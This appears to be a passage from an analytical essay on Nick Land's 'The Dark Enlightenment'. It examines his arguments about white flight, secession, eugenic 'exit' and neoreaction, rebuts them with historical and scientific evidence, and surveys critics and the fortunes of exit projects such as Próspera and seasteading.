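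Land spends much of Parts 4a and 4b on the affair. He mocks the outrage but also criticises Derbyshire. He finds it menacing that Derbyshire writes "American blacks" and not "black Americans", because this treats race as the whole of what people are rather than as a description of them. He also takes up an objection from the journalists William Saletan and Noah Millman that nobody meets a population, and that an average is a poor substitute for knowing the person in front of you. Millman adds that Derbyshire's advice would be wrong even if all his statistics were right.

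The dismissal is weaker evidence of thought control than Land suggests. National Review is a private magazine that no longer wanted to be associated with a writer, so it ended the relationship, which is the kind of exit Land usually recommends to people who disagree.

Derbyshire interests Land mainly because he turned white flight into explicit advice: "Don't argue, flee." Land contrasts the safe streets of Singapore and Shanghai with American inner cities, where he says civilisation has collapsed. He leaves open whether the Asian cities are safe because of heredity, culture or both. In his account, white Americans responded to the collapse by moving to the suburbs, without making demands or trying to win an argument. He therefore sees white flight as exit without voice and considers it the first spontaneous impulse of the dark enlightenment.

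White flight was real. In 2010 the economist Leah Boustan studied northern and western cities between 1940 and 1970, when many black Southerners moved there. Cities that attracted migrants may have differed in other ways, so she predicted each city's arrivals from economic conditions in the South and from where earlier migrants had settled. She estimated that each black arrival led to 2.7 white departures.

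But these departures don't closely match Land's story of people fleeing terror. Many happened in the 1940s and 1950s, before the great rise in violent crime. Boustan later found that many of the families who left had lived far from any black neighbourhood, and that some moved to avoid sharing city taxes and schools with poorer newcomers. If Land is right that a group average is no guide to a person you know, a family that moves out because a black family moved in next door is also making a mistake.

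### Who was allowed to leave?

White flight is a poor model of exit mainly because the state helped white families leave and stopped black families from following them. From 1934 the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages, which made suburban houses much cheaper to buy. Its manual recommended covenants that barred black residents, and its appraisers gave lower ratings to black neighbourhoods. Courts enforced such covenants until 1948, and federal law did not ban discrimination by most sellers and landlords until 1968. The historian Kenneth Jackson notes that in 1960 none of the 82,000 residents of Levittown, a suburb on Long Island, were black. Government also built the highways, and Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that each new one through a central city reduced that city's population by about 18%.

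Land mentions cars and the suburban ideal but not the covenants or the loans. He could reply with his epigraph from the writer Heather Mac Donald, who says that suburbs resist poor newcomers because of their behaviour, and that skin colour is only a proxy for it. But covenants excluded black people regardless of how they behaved. A defender of exit could say more plausibly that these barriers were government policies, which libertarians should oppose, and that people kept moving out after 1968. In that case, the remedy is to open the same exit to everyone, which is what fair housing campaigners wanted.

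Land accuses critics of white flight of wanting to lock people in. In Part 4c he imagines a "Cracker Factory" ("cracker" is a slur for poor white Southerners) with "Escape is racist" written over its gate. Once people accept that slogan, he argues, any attempt to get away from the state looks like an attempt to get away from black people, and every exit is blocked. He is right that wanting to leave does not prove racism, but one can accept a family's right to move and still object to the rules that kept its black neighbours from moving too.

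Land also quotes Martin Luther King's 1963 speech at length. He counts its images of the Exodus and the Underground Railroad as exit, but not King's hope of ending segregation. King was asking for exit as well as a voice when he complained in the speech that black Americans could mostly move only from a smaller ghetto to a larger one, but Land leaves out this complaint.

### Cousins, Confederates and secession

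Land believes that "fundamental socio-historical forces are crackerizing libertarianism". As evidence, he lists connections between free-market libertarians and admirers of the old South. The Mises Institute began in Auburn, Alabama, and Ron Paul's newsletters contained racist remarks in the 1980s. The libertarian Tom Palmer accused Hoppe and the writer Lew Rockwell of welcoming racists and cranks. Land admits that he chose these points crudely and prejudicially.

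The alliance between libertarians and the traditional South puzzles Land, because libertarians want contracts between strangers, while the South valued family, honour and place. He explains the contrast with a theory from the blogger hbdchick. The medieval Church banned cousin marriage in north-western Europe. Over many generations, she argues, this favoured people who cooperated with strangers, while populations that kept marrying their cousins, including those of Britain's Celtic fringe, stayed clannish. Land uses the theory against the Nazis, arguing that if Europeans prospered because their ethnic loyalty was weak, a politics of ethnic loyalty destroys what made them successful.

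Some evidence links marriage rules to psychology. In 2019 Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that populations with longer exposure to the Western Church had weaker kinship ties, and were more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. They found the same pattern among regions within Europe and among the children of immigrants living in the same country. They explain it culturally, arguing that children who grow up in small families surrounded by strangers learn different habits from children who grow up in clans. Since children inherit both genes and habits from their parents, these comparisons can't rule out a genetic effect. But hbdchick's theory also requires that the relevant genes changed, and Land gives no evidence that they did.

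Land concludes that secession brings libertarians and neo-Confederates together, and he sees no future for liberty in the English-speaking world without it. He says the American Civil War was fully about slavery and also fully about states' rights. In his account, the Union's victory freed the slaves but also discredited independence, so anyone who has since wanted a smaller government has sounded like a defender of slavery.

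But the slave states were not fighting for exit in general. South Carolina seceded in 1860 partly to stop slaves from escaping, and when it explained its decision, one of its main grievances was that northern states failed to return runaways.

Land has kept to this programme. In ŠUM's interview *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, he calls the basic tendency of the age "disintegrative" and expects that it will become increasingly hard to hold the United States together.

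### Leaving the species

Part 4f sets aside the dispute between genes and culture. Land argues that biology lets people change what it discovers, so they can engineer human nature. He uses the term "bionic horizon" for the point at which a population becomes indistinguishable from its technology. He draws on the biologist John H. Campbell, who thought that most evolution happens in tiny groups. Campbell imagined elites writing new genes for themselves and, within ten generations, moving as far beyond other humans as humans are beyond apes, in which case secession means founding a new species. Land tells racial nationalists who hope their grandchildren will look like them to "think face tentacles".

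Land's idea of an elite that engineers itself into a new species breaks with white nationalism. The Awl remarks that people who want to preserve a race can't rely on allies with that goal. Jordan Carroll's *Speculative Whiteness* stresses what the two camps share. Land would admit wealthy East Asians to his elite, but he describes the masses in the old language of white supremacy, as violent, unintelligent and unable to wait. Carroll concludes that the elite's departure from the planet and the species is still white flight.

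In a 2014 post, Land called his position "hyper-racism". He predicted that successful people would increasingly have children with each other, forming a genetically superior class divided from everyone else by status rather than colour. Shut Down LD50, a campaign group quoted by e-flux, considers this eugenics that justifies class rule.

The prediction is also weak as biology. New species normally form when populations stop interbreeding, but rich and poor people still have children together, and even a modest number of marriages between classes keeps genes moving in both directions. Deliberate selection would also be slow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos, using the genetic scores then available, would add about 2.5 IQ points.

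## Who has taken up the essay, and how have critics read it?

The first readers of "The Dark Enlightenment" were bloggers who already knew Moldbug. Land joined them after the 2012 American election with a blog called Xenosystems, where he continued to argue against politics. "Our cause is depoliticization," he wrote in a 2013 post that Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* quotes. The bloggers sorted themselves into religious traditionalists, ethnic nationalists and "techno-commercialists" like Land. The three groups agreed on little except that democracy and equality were mistakes.

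The press noticed the movement in November 2013, when Klint Finley described it in "Geeks for Monarchy" for TechCrunch. In January 2014, Jamie Bartlett of The Telegraph called it "sophisticated neo-fascism". Park MacDougald discussed Land's essay at length in The Awl, complaining that earlier accounts had looked mostly at Moldbug. He found the essay unfocused, but thought it might describe fairly realistically what it would take to bring back laissez-faire capitalism, since voters keep rejecting that system. Lind had started from the same observation about voters and concluded that libertarians should be ignored.

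In early 2017 parts of the art and theory world, where Land's older work was popular, broke with him. The LD50 gallery in east London had held talks on neoreaction the summer before, with Land among the speakers. When artists and activists found out, they campaigned to close the gallery and demonstrated outside it in February. Its director, Lucia Diego, replied that art should let people explore ideas freely, including distasteful ones. In March the New Centre for Research & Practice, a school where Land taught, cut ties with him. According to Wikipedia's *Nick Land*, it objected to several of his tweets from that year about Muslims and immigrants. The school had opened in 2014, two years after the essay went online, so the essay had not stopped it from working with him.

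### Which Land are people reading?

Land's best-known admirer is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 names Land among several dozen "patron saints" and credits him with the idea of a "techno-capital machine". The idea comes from Land's work in the 1990s. His 1994 talk "Meltdown" describes markets and machines driving each other on until they escape human control. Andreessen adopts the idea of this self-driving process and expects it to make people rich, but he does not adopt the politics of "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), since his manifesto lists authoritarianism among its enemies.

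Much of the later interest follows this pattern. In October 2025 Tucker Carlson and his guest Conrad Flynn discussed Land for nearly half an hour on Carlson's programme, but their subject was whether Silicon Valley is summoning demons through AI. Andreessen's firm, a16z, billed Land as "Silicon Valley’s favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher" when it covered him on its podcast. The essay's title has thus become a label for Land himself, whichever of his works people read.

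The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) has the best first-hand evidence of who these readers are. In February 2026, its reporter attended a party for Land at the San Francisco house of David Holz, the founder of the AI company Midjourney. About a hundred people came, and several said they worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. Guests asked Land what would become of humanity and why anyone should still have children, and their questions did not suggest particularly right-wing views. People in the industry also told the magazine that more reading groups were taking up his work. The profile shows that Land has readers in influential jobs, but it does not identify anything that one of them did differently because of him.

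Other writers make stronger claims about Land's influence on weaker evidence. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona warns that the people building the future are listening to Land. As evidence, he cites Andreessen's list and the remark that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a worn copy of *Fanged Noumena*. But that book collects Land's writings from 1987 to 2007, the latest of which predate "The Dark Enlightenment" by five years. Flynn told Carlson that Land's ideas are "huge in Silicon Valley". When Compact asked Land whether this was true, he said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there.

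The essay's clearest effect was to give the movement a name and a philosophical introduction to Moldbug. It is harder to credit Land with spreading exit as a slogan, because the investor Balaji Srinivasan took the term directly from Hirschman in his widely watched October 2013 talk, "Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit", as Kling had done before Land. Yarvin's political influence is also better documented than Land's. The New Yorker notes that Vice-President JD Vance has cited Yarvin as an influence, and people could read Yarvin's blog without having heard of Land.

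### What Land says now

Land still holds the essay's political ideal but has given up much of its diagnosis. At the San Francisco party where he and Yarvin first met, an audience member asked how the Dark Enlightenment had changed. According to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, Land answered that Moldbug's model of government was "completely unsurpassed" and that it would be fantastic to see the world shattered into a patchwork of microstates. He added: "But I don’t think, in the short term, anyone is seeing that now." Another questioner asked about the neoreactionary saying that society always moves left. Land said that it doesn't, and that he had never said so. The saying is Moldbug's, but Land's denial is hard to reconcile with Part 1 of his essay, where the state only grows and no election can reverse it.

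In the interview published by Lê, *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land also recalls that he and Thiel had thought politics was simply destroying capitalism. He now finds this "neoreactionary despair" a bit overstated, since capitalism survived well enough to produce today's AI. The urgency of leaving, in the 2012 argument, depended on the claim that democracies were consuming everything they had. If a democracy can host the largest technological boom of the age, people have more time to repair it. Land does not draw that conclusion. He points out that no country has adopted a libertarian social model, and that even Javier Milei, Argentina's free-market president, would look like a beginner to a strict Austrian economist.

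In the same interview, Land values neo-cameralism less for its answer than for the question it raises about what he and Moldbug call sovereign property. Ordinary property depends on recognition by a state, which can withdraw it, while sovereign property is whatever its owner can defend without anyone's permission, as a state defends its territory. Land thinks libertarians assume this problem away when they describe how markets would work without political interference. Moldbug's answer is to turn power into shares, and Land applies it to newspapers too. He says the New York Times can make or ruin companies through its influence on politics, so somebody should quantify that influence and let its holders trade it. But a newspaper has influence because readers believe it, and they might stop believing it once they learned that its verdicts were for sale.

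Land has also cooled towards China, which he once regarded as the future of capitalism. He tells Lê that China was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" for centuries, that its Communist Party could still tear the market down at any time, and that Chinese dominance of the world would be a bad outcome. He attributes this partly to an inborn Chinese disposition, without giving evidence. He makes a better argument from history, that capitalism started in northern Italy because rival city-states could not agree to suppress it, and an engineer whom one city turned away could sell his skills to the next. This supports having many competing states, but it doesn't justify silencing the people in them. Florence and Venice, among the richest of those cities, were for long periods republics in which at least some citizens had a voice.

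Land now sounds more like a disappointed liberal than an enemy of liberalism. He told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that he worries about mass immigration "because I like liberalism", which in his view needs trust and continuity. By liberalism he means the old English kind, with limited government, free trade and decentralised power, and he believes it suits some populations better than others. He also cares who wins elections. D'Ancona reports him saying that a Democratic victory in 2028 would be "an utter catastrophe" because of the immigration that would follow. He would have little reason to mind if he thought voting was futile. His fear of immigration is also hard to reconcile with "free exit", since people can leave one state only if another lets them in.

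Land told Compact that Thiel is too secular. Thiel has lectured on the Antichrist, whom he associates with a world government that halts technology in the name of safety. Land objects that Thiel still thinks in "secular historical time", in which people could make history go wrong. Land himself believes in something like providence.

Vincent Lê, a philosopher in Melbourne and Land's most sympathetic academic reader, challenges him on this point. Lê's *Unknown Lands*, launched in May 2026, deals with Land's accelerationism and is the first book-length appraisal of him, according to The Paris End (2026). In their conversation, Lê argues that anyone who pursues a goal must improve the means to it and test them against rivals, so capitalism in a broad sense is inescapable and politics can only speed it up or slow it down. On that view, nobody would need to escape democracy to save capitalism.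 Land agrees with much of this but replies that whole civilisations have kept capitalism in check, and that theorists who expect it to win because it makes sense are deluding themselves. He compares the difficulty to the one Calvinists had in reconciling God's plan with human choice, and does not resolve it.

### Disappointed Enlightenment, or ordinary reaction?

Hui (2017), in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, argues that neoreactionaries have what Hegel called an unhappy consciousness, meaning that they feel a contradiction in themselves and cannot think their way out of it. Their contradiction is about the Enlightenment. They blame it for democracy and equality, but they see themselves as Voltaires defying a church. Moldbug takes his model of government from Frederick the Great, who said his principal occupation was to combat ignorance and prejudice, and who rejected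 the divine right of kings that Moldbug defends. Hui adds that monarchy also had defenders within the Enlightenment, so Land is partly repeating an old dispute between the Enlightenment's moderate and radical wings.

Hui thinks globalisation is the real source of the unhappiness. As long as the West exported its technology and values to everyone else, it could believe in universal progress. Once Asian economies caught up, some Westerners decided that equality and political correctness were holding them back, and imagined Shanghai or Singapore as places that had given up politics for productivity. Hui's account explains the mood of "The Dark Enlightenment" well, including its admiration for Asian cities. But it doesn't show whether Land is right about politicians' incentives, because an anxious person may still have a sound argument. It also fits Land less well than Thiel, who wrote in 2004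 about saving the West. Hui himself notices that Land seems to quietly move away from Moldbug as the essay goes on, towards his own interest in replacing humanity.

The philosopher Ray Brassier, who studied under Land at Warwick and helped to edit *Fanged Noumena*, told The Guardian in 2017 that Land had gone from declaring politics dead to "completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff". Much of the essay supports this view, since complaints about mob rule, welfare and crime are far older than the internet. But the old reactionaries wanted monarchy, church and nation to last, while Land looks forward to the end of the human species. Elizabeth Sandifer takes that side of him seriously in *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. She reads Land, Moldbug and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky almost as authors of horror fiction, each reasoning his way towards something monstrous. Her approach explains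 the essay's tone, which critics will miss if they only check its claims.

In *The Dark Enlightenment and the Anthropocene* (2021), the political scientist Timothy Luke complains that neoreactionaries ignore the fact that Madison, Hamilton and Adams also distrusted democracy and built checks against it into the American constitution. This is a little unfair to Land, who quotes several of the founders and argues that their checks failed. Luke more convincingly observes that the engineers who despise the state often work in an industry that grew through government investment.

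### Software and secession

Harrison Smith and Roger Burrows's "Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit" (2021) examines Urbit, a network of personal servers that Yarvin designed and Thiel's investment fund backed. Urbit sells its addresses as property and keeps them scarce. The 256 top-level addresses, called "galaxies", issue about 65,000 "stars", which issue some four billion "planets" for individual users. A user who dislikes the star that connects him to the network can move to another that accepts him. Smith and Burrows see the design as a small working model of a world divided into gov-corps. They concede that Urbit may never succeed, but argue that such projects show their backers understand freedom as owning a piece of a system and being able to switch providers. A network differs most from a country in how easily a person can switch, because his files move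 with him.

The historian Quinn Slobodian places exit in a longer history. His *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) follows market radicals who admired Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai and hoped to break the world into ever smaller jurisdictions. He points out that governments create most special economic zones for their own purposes, so a zone usually extends a state's power instead of escaping it. In *Hayek's Bastards* (2025) he turns to race. After the Cold War, he argues, some followers of Mises and Hayek feared that feminism, civil rights and environmentalism would carry on where socialism had stopped. They looked to nature for limits on equality and found them in theories of inherited intelligence, which they combined with support for closed borders and gold.

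If Slobodian is right, people around Hoppe and the Mises Institute moved from libertarian economics to racial difference twenty years before Land did. That weakens Land's picture of libertarians drifting towards the old South under the pressure of events, since some of their leaders had sought the alliance out. Still, favouring exit need not lead to ideas about racial difference. Friedman and Somin argue for exit without any theory of race, and Somin wants open borders.

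### Does "fascist" fit?

MacDougald thought the label "fascist" fitted Land poorly. Fascists mobilise the masses, reorganise the whole of society and glorify violence, whereas Land wants the masses to stay out of government and shop around for a better one. MacDougald called Land's proposed system a formalised capitalist technocracy and found its coldness more disturbing than any likeness to fascism, because it places no value on a person who produces nothing measurable.

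Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor use a wider definition of fascism. *The rise of end times fascism* (Klein and Taylor, 2025), an essay they expanded into a book in September 2026, describes company-run cities as part of a larger far-right project of surviving a catastrophe in comfort. In *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, a review of the book, Pothast (2026) explains their reasoning. To them, fascism is "capitalism with bared teeth", which recruits anxious working people to serve the corporate class at the expense of some despised group and turns methods from the colonies on people at home. They argue that fascist leaders today, unlike earlier ones, expect the world to end and promise only a bunker for the few.

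In *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master*, the novelist Will Self (2026) objects that they have made one movement out of many, writing that "convergence is not cohesion, still less command". AI companies want more energy because their competitors do, states subsidise them for fear of falling behind, and fossil-fuel firms exploit the demand. The warming climate then drives migration, which nationalists use to gain support. No one has to intend the whole process. Self is appalled by it, but his description is surprisingly close to Land's own account of capitalism as something that happens to people.

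Whether "The Dark Enlightenment" is fascist depends on which feature of fascism one considers essential. Land scorns popular movements and rejects Nazism, so the essay does not fit any definition based on mass mobilisation. But it does contain the ideas that worry Klein and Taylor, the ranking of human beings and the escape of a chosen few. Calling it fascist also risks obscuring what is unusual about it, because Land would break nations up rather than make one great, as fascists promised to do.

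### From leaving politics to entering it

Attempts to build an exit have gone badly so far. The Seasteading Institute reached an agreement with French Polynesia in January 2017 to explore a floating settlement there, but the plan met local opposition and the agreement lapsed the next year. In 2019 an American and his Thai partner moved into a small floating home off Phuket. The Thai authorities treated it as a threat to national sovereignty, and the navy towed it away. By then Thiel had told The New York Times that seasteads were not quite feasible to engineer and were far in the future.

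Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has got further. It is a privately run zone with its own regulations and arbitrators, and its investors include a fund that Friedman runs with money from Thiel and Andreessen. A 2013 Honduran law made it possible. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish such zones, Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's company has kept operating while it seeks almost 11 billion dollars from Honduras before an international tribunal, under a trade treaty. Its experience counts against the doctrine in two ways. Other people's voice could undo the exit, and the company sought protection from a court above the state, the kind of authority that Moldbug says cannot bind a sovereign. A new president, Nasry Asfura, took office in January 2026, so the zone's future again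 depends partly on elected politicians.

In *The Network State* (2022), Srinivasan proposes that a community form online, buy land in many places and finally persuade existing governments to recognise it. In 2024 he opened a school for members of such communities in Forest City, a half-empty development in Malaysia. Its students are subject to Malaysian law, and no government has recognised a network state.

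Meanwhile, the people who had talked of leaving politics were spending heavily on it. Thiel gave 2.6 million dollars to a group supporting Ron Paul's presidential campaign in 2012, three years after his essay. In July 2016 he spoke for Donald Trump at the Republican convention, and he later joined Trump's transition team. In 2021 and 2022 he gave about 15 million dollars to a group backing Vance's Senate campaign. By 2025 Vance was vice-president, and Trump had hired Elon Musk to cut the federal government.

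Compact finds it ironic that the neoreactionary coalition, which formed on blogs around 2012 and dismissed voting, has now come close to power through voting. On this reading, Thiel and his allies tried exit, found it too hard, and then discovered that voice worked for them. Land accepts the irony. He told the magazine that he has been in "back to the drawing board mode" since Trump's return, and that he cannot claim to have foreseen any of it.

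One can also read the turn as preparation for exit. Every exit project so far has needed some government's permission, so it makes sense to capture the government that can grant the most. Trump promised in 2023 to build ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Klein and Taylor report that Trey Goff, who lobbies for such cities, expected legislation for company-run ones to be finished by the end of 2025. Thiel's fear of a world government also fits this reading, because a single global state would leave nowhere to go, and only politics can prevent one.

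The evidence fits the first reading better. Congress passed no such law in 2025, and the administration has raised tariffs and tightened immigration, making trade between countries more expensive and migration harder. A patchwork of competing states would need both to be easy. Some of Land's admirers no longer seem to want such a patchwork. At the San Francisco party, the podcaster Justin Murphy, who had hosted Yarvin's return to public life in 2020, told VICE that the siege was over: "We’ve got AI! We’ve got crypto! We’ve got power!"
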